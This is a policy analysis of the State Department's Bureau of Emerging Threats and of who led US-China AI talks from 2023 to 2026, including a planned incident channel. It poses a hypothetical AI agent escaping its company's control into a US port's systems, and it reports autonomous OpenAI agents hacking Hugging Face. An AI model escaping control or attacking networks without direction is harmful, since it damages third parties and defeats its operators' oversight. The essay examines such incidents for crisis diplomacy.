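A government can be very good at punishing hostile uses of AI and still have no way of handling an AI accident. Suppose an AI agent spreads from a Chinese company's servers into the computers of an American port, and the cranes stop. If Chinese officials ordered this, ET's approach is right, and the United States should gather evidence, build a coalition and penalize Beijing. If the agent escaped the company's control, Chinese officials may be as surprised as American ones. In that case, sanctions would punish their government for something it did not choose, and might persuade it that Washington wanted a confrontation. It would help much more if an official in Beijing could quickly explain what had happened and how to stop the agent.

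In the first hours, nobody would know which of these was true. The Chinese government would have a reason to tell Washington about an accident early, but less reason if the American office receiving the message were also responsible for penalties, because an admission could become evidence. Unlike ET, which was set up to judge, the department's existing risk reduction center passes messages on without judging them, which avoids some of this problem.

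ET also needs to learn information that rivals want to hide, and to keep its sources secret. Reducing shared risk instead requires each side to reveal something about itself, such as how it tests its systems or which kinds of incident it will report.

Accusations and agreed rules can still support each other. An accusation carries more weight when governments have already agreed on what is unacceptable, and a rule means little if nobody faces consequences for breaking it. ET's position in the T family, alongside ACN, could make it easier to combine the two. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Computer Weekly that the placement was "the right instinct" because it treats cyber, AI and space as part of the same strategic discussion as nuclear and conventional weapons.

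Krell also remarked that AI was cutting military decisions from days to minutes, faster than diplomats can work. He meant this as advice to ET to move quickly, but it is also a reason to agree on rules and channels before a crisis, because even a fast bureau will be too late if it starts after the shooting begins. American military AI poses this danger as much as any other country's, but ET's mandate covers only other countries' systems.

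### Did the department have no answer before?

DiNanno told senators that the department previously "did not anticipate or respond to" the ways adversaries could weaponize new technology, and that Rubio had created ET to close this gap. The record of the offices ET replaced does not support such a broad claim.

Trump's first administration had seen the problem and approved a bureau to address it. According to the State Department's *Secretary Pompeo Approves New Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies Bureau* (2021), the bureau's job was securing critical technologies, "reducing the likelihood of cyber conflict" and prevailing in strategic cyber competition. The bureau never opened. Secretary Blinken put the plan under review, as Bugos reported in *State Reviews Plans for New Tech Bureau* (2021), and created CDP instead.

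Pompeo's mission statement was broader than DiNanno's description of ET in one respect. It covered both competition and making conflict less likely, whereas DiNanno assigned the reduction of unintended escalation to another bureau.

CDP responded to hostile uses of technology. According to Defense One, it helped expose Chinese hacking of American critical infrastructure and was still working on international agreements against spyware in April 2025, the month Rubio announced its move. The GAO described CDP's work to build coalitions against digital threats and promote norms for how governments behave online. The arms control bureau covered space security and military AI, and the nonproliferation bureau tried to keep sensitive technology away from rivals. The department's 2024 digital strategy planned for the possibility of AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure.

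DiNanno's point is partly right. The work was scattered, no unit was dedicated solely to assessing future technological threats, and the GAO found that CDP struggled to define roles, hire staff and acquire expertise. There is also no well-known case of the old offices penalizing a government for misusing AI. It would be fairer to say that the department had answers to hostile cyber operations, and partial ones for space and sensitive technology, but only early plans for AI. Part of the gap was also recent, since the department closed the technology envoy's office and laid off its civil servants in the same month that it reorganized the T family around ET.

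Krell objected to the bureau's name because the threats it covers had emerged long ago. That also counts against DiNanno's claim that ET would move the department from reacting to anticipating, at least for cyberattacks. The objection is weaker for AI, where attacks are changing quickly.

### The dispute with the cyber bureau

CDP's supporters objected to the overlap before ET had any public structure. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said Rubio's plan went against Congress's decision to bring the parts of cyber diplomacy together (Livesay, *FDD sees potential cyber coordination issues under State Dept. reorganization plan*, 2025). A former cyber diplomat gave a similar warning a week after the launch, Inside Cybersecurity reported.

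The objection has some legal basis, because the law still makes CDP's ambassador responsible for responding to cyber incidents. A foreign ministry that wants to discuss an attack could call either CDP, which has the legal duty, or the Bureau of Emerging Threats, which has most of the staff.

James Lewis, another former cyber diplomat, took the opposite view. He praised CDP's record but said the problems had become "a little more military", and that leaving the economic side to CDP would let the security staff concentrate on deterrence (Livesay, 2025, *Former cyber diplomat Lewis sees State Dept. reorganization benefiting cyber mission*). This is the best argument for ET's cyber role, because a diplomat who has to both promote American cloud services and threaten sanctions may do neither very well.

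The argument is stronger for conventional hacking than for AI. A single dispute over an AI agent may involve both the company that built it, which is CDP's responsibility, and a hostile government that used it, which is ET's.

In the department's brief answer, DiNanno told senators that ET leads the department's efforts against national security threats in cyberspace "alongside" CDP. This gives ET the lead on security, which fits Lewis's reasoning, but leaves unclear who decides when an issue is both commercial and a threat. CDP also had no confirmed ambassador to argue its side until August 2026.

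### What ET has done on AI

Very little of ET's work on AI is public. In March, DiNanno told senators about one concrete result from the bureau, the American inspection of China's Zhongshan station in Antarctica, which he presented as an example of its work on space security. He gave no example for AI, which is not surprising in itself because ET had formally launched only a few days earlier.

By early December, ET had still not clearly led an AI case. The department has not published an ET strategy on AI or an agreement that the bureau negotiated, and no public accusation or sanction over the malicious use of AI is clearly the bureau's work. It is unknown whether ET played a part in Rubio's July cable on the "kill switch", and the Treasury secretary has been the public lead in the AI talks with China.

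ET's public silence is weak evidence of inactivity on some of its tasks and better evidence on others. Threat assessments are usually classified, and a private warning to a foreign ministry leaves no public trace, so ET may have done a good deal of both. Penalties should be more visible, because they deter other governments only if those governments hear about them. The promotion of an American "gold standard" for AI security should also be visible, because it requires persuading other countries to adopt the standard.

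The department's one well-documented decision on AI that autumn was about vocabulary. In October, an internal cable extended Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", to the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles, except in legal language and historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. ET's website should have changed as a result, but none of the bureau's five offices needed a new name because none has "artificial intelligence" in its title.

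## Who has led AI talks with China, 2023–2026

In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led talks with China that produced a standing dialogue on AI and an agreement to open a channel for AI incidents. These talks were the most important American diplomacy on AI that year, and they took place outside the Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) and, as far as public accounts show, outside the State Department. State Department officials had led or co-led the American side in the two earlier rounds.

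| | Arms control consultation, November 2023 | Geneva AI talks, May 2024 | AI dialogue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | Mallory Stewart, assistant secretary of state | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council (NSC) and Seth Center, the State Department's acting technology envoy | Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary |
| Chinese lead | Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department | The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania | He Lifeng, vice-premier |
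| Others taking part | Unclear | On the Chinese side, agencies for science, industry, economic planning and the internet | Jamieson Greer, US trade representative |
| Subjects | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, export control, outer space | AI risks, including military uses | AI incidents, testing of advanced models, human control |
| Result | A promise to stay in touch | No agreement at the time; a statement by the two presidents on nuclear weapons six months later | The dialogue, a planned incident channel and a spoken pledge on military AI |

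### Arms control officials meet in Washington

Stewart met Sun on 6 November 2023. According to *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they discussed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, export control, compliance with the bans on biological and chemical weapons, outer space and several related matters. AI is not on the list. Since the list is only a summary, one side may have raised AI in passing, but it was evidently not a main subject, even though Stewart's bureau was collecting endorsements for the Political Declaration that week.

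The meeting brought together specialists of similar rank, and Stewart's bureau, which knew arms control best, had the expertise to negotiate an agreement. The two sides agreed that they should "maintain communication and exchanges", but China did not want an agreement, and the talks soon stalled.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The AI talks began separately from Stewart's consultation. The two governments decided that same month to hold formal talks on AI, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Their officials met in Geneva six months later.

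The State Department shared the American lead with the White House. The Foreign Ministry's North America specialists led for China, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a "mismatch" because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese officials could report an American explanation of model testing to Beijing, but many of them probably could not have given a comparable explanation in return.

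The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to its earlier climate talks with Washington, which China used partly to steady the whole relationship. The Americans treated Geneva as a specialized discussion of security and technology. Brookings describes military uses of AI as the focus, but the agencies supporting the Chinese delegation dealt with science, industry, economic planning and the internet, so Beijing had probably prepared for a wider conversation.

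Sandia judged the outcomes modest. The clearest came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the 2026 talks, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The statement covers only the final decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the software that might warn a president of an incoming attack or recommend a response. Neither side can check whether the other is complying. Still, Xi accepted the idea from Biden after China had refused to endorse a summit document with similar language in Seoul earlier that year. The Geneva talks may have helped, though it is hard to say how much.

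Asia Society reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department envoy's post survived the change of administration, mainly because of who had staffed the channel. Chhabra worked for the White House and Center was only an acting envoy, so no permanent office was responsible for calling the next meeting. A former official quoted in the newspaper article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found the team "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested.

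That conversation took place before Trump took office and at least six months before the department laid off the envoy's staff. The Geneva talks, like the Political Declaration, seem to have stopped because the new administration did not want them.

### How the talks restarted

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments held no AI dialogue for more than two years. The Trump administration's attitude changed after Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, because the model was far better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, officials from both countries quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted an AI channel like those it had in other areas.

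Accounts differ on whether Trump and Xi agreed at the Beijing summit to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that they did. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they discussed the idea but did not formalize it. Both accounts could be true if the presidents agreed in principle and left the arrangements to their staff. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the governments had still announced few details in July.

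By then the White House seems to have chosen Bessent as its negotiator. Four sources told Reuters that he would lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. In May he had said that there would be no AI discussions with China if China were ahead in the technology.

Bessent and He Lifeng met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York to discuss trade. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, mentions AI in one sentence at the end, after the economic consultations. Bessent told reporters afterward that the two sides now had an AI dialogue and might hold another round in about two months. Bessent also said the United States had proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten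 national security.

The American agenda included both shared dangers and complaints. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Washington was worried that China would build a model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos, and it wanted to raise distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. On 8 September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

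The White House announced the superintelligence dialogue and incident channel with China late on 25 September, the last day of Xi's state visit to Washington. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote on X that dialogue could not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The administration had cited the same concern about global governance when it voted against the UN resolution on military AI in 2025, so the new talks did not reverse its policy on multilateral bodies.

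### One dialogue with two names

The American and Chinese announcements differ in small but important ways. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

- The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
- The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026".
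- Each announced a channel for incidents, the White House for "SI incidents" and the State Council for "AI incidents".

Trump had posted on social media that he disliked the term AI, and he used "super intelligence" in his speech to the UN that month. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name. Chinese officials did not use it in their announcement, and neither did Xinhua's bulletin on the agreement, *Urgent* (2026).

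The State Department's cable extended the change in wording to its diplomats, DiMolfetta and Heckman reported less than four weeks after the summit. Those diplomats now say "super intelligence" to foreign officials who mostly say "AI". The cable exempts legal language, so the department can presumably keep the Political Declaration's title unchanged.

Many researchers and companies use "superintelligence" only for AI that far exceeds human ability, but an AI incident can happen without any such system. A Chinese duty officer who receives an English message about an "SI incident" should not have to guess whether the Americans mean an ordinary hacking agent or something much more alarming. The two governments could prevent this confusion by agreeing on a definition of an incident that mentions neither "AI" nor "SI".

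### The incident channel

On 17 November, two months after the announcement, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent's description had also shifted from incidents that "could threaten national security" in September to "serious" incidents in November, which could cover much more.

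An alert would have to pass through several hands:

1. A company discovers that its AI system has broken into a foreign network or caused some other harm abroad, and tells its own government.
2. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report.
3. Someone on duty sends a message that the other government can authenticate and understand.
4. The officer who receives it passes it to technical experts, and to the military or police if they might otherwise respond.
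5. The two governments keep exchanging information until someone has stopped the system.

The governments have not said how they would handle any of these steps. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the channel would need designated contacts, agreed categories of incidents, and emergency procedures. He thought it could work without deep trust because it requires only that both sides admit they are vulnerable.

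Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at RSIS in Singapore, saw a gap in the plan's first step because it did not involve companies. A government cannot warn another about an incident it has not heard of. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents, acting without human direction, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. American officials could easily contact Hugging Face, but a Chinese target might have suspected a deliberate attack.

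Past channels give some reason to doubt that better staffing in Washington is enough. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A better-staffed office in Washington would not have helped, because Beijing did not answer the calls. The channel therefore needs a Chinese official with permission to answer as well as an American who knows what to send.

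### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and they do not appear to have announced a session, a delegation or a result by early December. The exchange may have happened inside the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech the week before, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials could also have met without announcing it.

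Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to protect America's lead. In Shenzhen he still said he would not allow strong regulation.

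Bessent then announced the pledge on military AI, but according to AsiaOne, he first spoke of "any military decisions" made by AI and later in the same interview of "major" military operations. A ship's defenses may have to fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can approve each shot, so the first wording could restrict weapons that many navies already use, while the second would not. The two governments would need a written text to settle which wording applies.

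Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The State Department's role in the AI talks with China is unclear. Public accounts of the September talks name only two American participants, Bessent and Greer. State Department diplomats may well have attended too, since cabinet officials rarely travel to such talks without staff and the governments do not seem to have published a full delegation list. If they did, neither Bessent nor the White House gave them a visible role.

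### Why Treasury led

When Reuters' sources named Bessent in July, the State Department no longer had the envoy's office, and its cyber bureau still had no confirmed ambassador. The department therefore had no obvious candidate to lead AI talks, which may have made it easier for the White House to choose somebody else.

But staff losses are a poor explanation for the choice of Bessent. Center's office was small when he shared the lead in Geneva, so the job did not require a large team. The head of ET was a career diplomat who had recently run the embassy in Beijing. A shortage of AI specialists would be a reason to pick an agency with plenty of them, but nothing suggests that the White House chose Bessent for his department's knowledge of AI.

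When Rubio reorganized the State Department in 2025, he was also national security adviser, so he oversaw both institutions that had led the Geneva talks. A shortage at the State Department would not explain why the NSC staff also gave up the lead. Rubio may have had too little time during the war against Iran, or he may have been content to leave AI to Treasury. No public evidence favors one explanation over the other.

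Trump appears to have trusted Bessent with the AI talks. Bessent kept responsibility for the subject from July to November, through two summits, and announced the main result himself. In his November speech he also said he had set up the dialogue "at President Trump's direction", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but this is weaker evidence because cabinet members routinely credit the president. Trump's reliance on Bessent also fits the habit that Schwartz and Wier complained of in presidents of both parties.

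China sent Foreign Ministry officials to discuss AI in 2023 and 2024, so it had no fixed preference for using economic officials. He Lifeng is much more senior than they were, and Beijing may have welcomed a chance to add AI to the trade talks he already led. If it still saw AI as a way to steady the relationship, those talks were a natural place for it. Neither government has said that China asked for AI to be included.

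The public evidence weakens the staffing explanation, but it does not show whether Bessent and He met because the president trusted Bessent or because China preferred He. They were already running the trade talks, so either reason would have led to the same meeting. Convenience may be explanation enough, since adding a subject to existing talks is quicker than setting up new ones. If the trade talks stopped but AI talks continued under another American, the economic channel would look like a convenience, whereas it would look essential if the AI talks stopped too.

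### Whether it matters who leads

Bessent's seniority probably helped. Stewart's specialists had made no progress with China, but four months after the Beijing summit, Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and a Chinese vice-premier had a dialogue and an agreed channel. This comparison somewhat overstates Bessent's contribution, because China also had more reason to talk about AI after Mythos than it had ever had to talk about its missiles.

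Treasury's lead role has a drawback, because AI safety is now discussed alongside tariffs and chips. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the trade truce was due to expire in January 2027. A government angry about tariffs could cancel the next AI exchange as an easy way to protest. Bessent said that competition would not affect the pledge on military AI, but he did not say the same about the dialogue. Brookings lists the relationship between the talks and chip export controls among the issues the two governments still have to settle.

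The larger problem may be the technical follow-up. A cabinet secretary has no time to draft definitions, test the communication link and argue over translations, and the relevant American experience is scattered.

| Follow-up task | Who has done similar work |
|---|---|
| Sending and receiving alerts at any hour | The State Department's National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center |
| Agreeing on what counts as an incident | The cyber bureau's former security staff, now in ET |
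| Writing down the pledge on military AI | The Pentagon, and the arms control staff who worked on the Political Declaration |
| Comparing tests of advanced models | AI companies and technical agencies outside the State Department |

Three of the four rows list people who work at the State Department or did until 2025. Bessent could sensibly use their help while keeping the lead, but he would need to know who they are. ET would also have to set aside its main job of countering adversaries, including China, while its staff helped build a channel with Beijing.

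The talks also have intelligence value, which depends on who attends. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the embassy in Beijing, said at an Asia Society event that Americans learn from dialogue where China is going with AI and what its weaknesses are. An economic official can learn some of this, but may not notice when a Chinese answer about model testing is evasive. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Deciding what is sensitive also takes specialists.

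The Geneva talks had specialists but no permanent office to support them, and they ended when the specialists left. The 2026 dialogue has much more political weight, but publicly it depends on Treasury Secretary Bessent, and neither government has named the officials who would continue it if he left.
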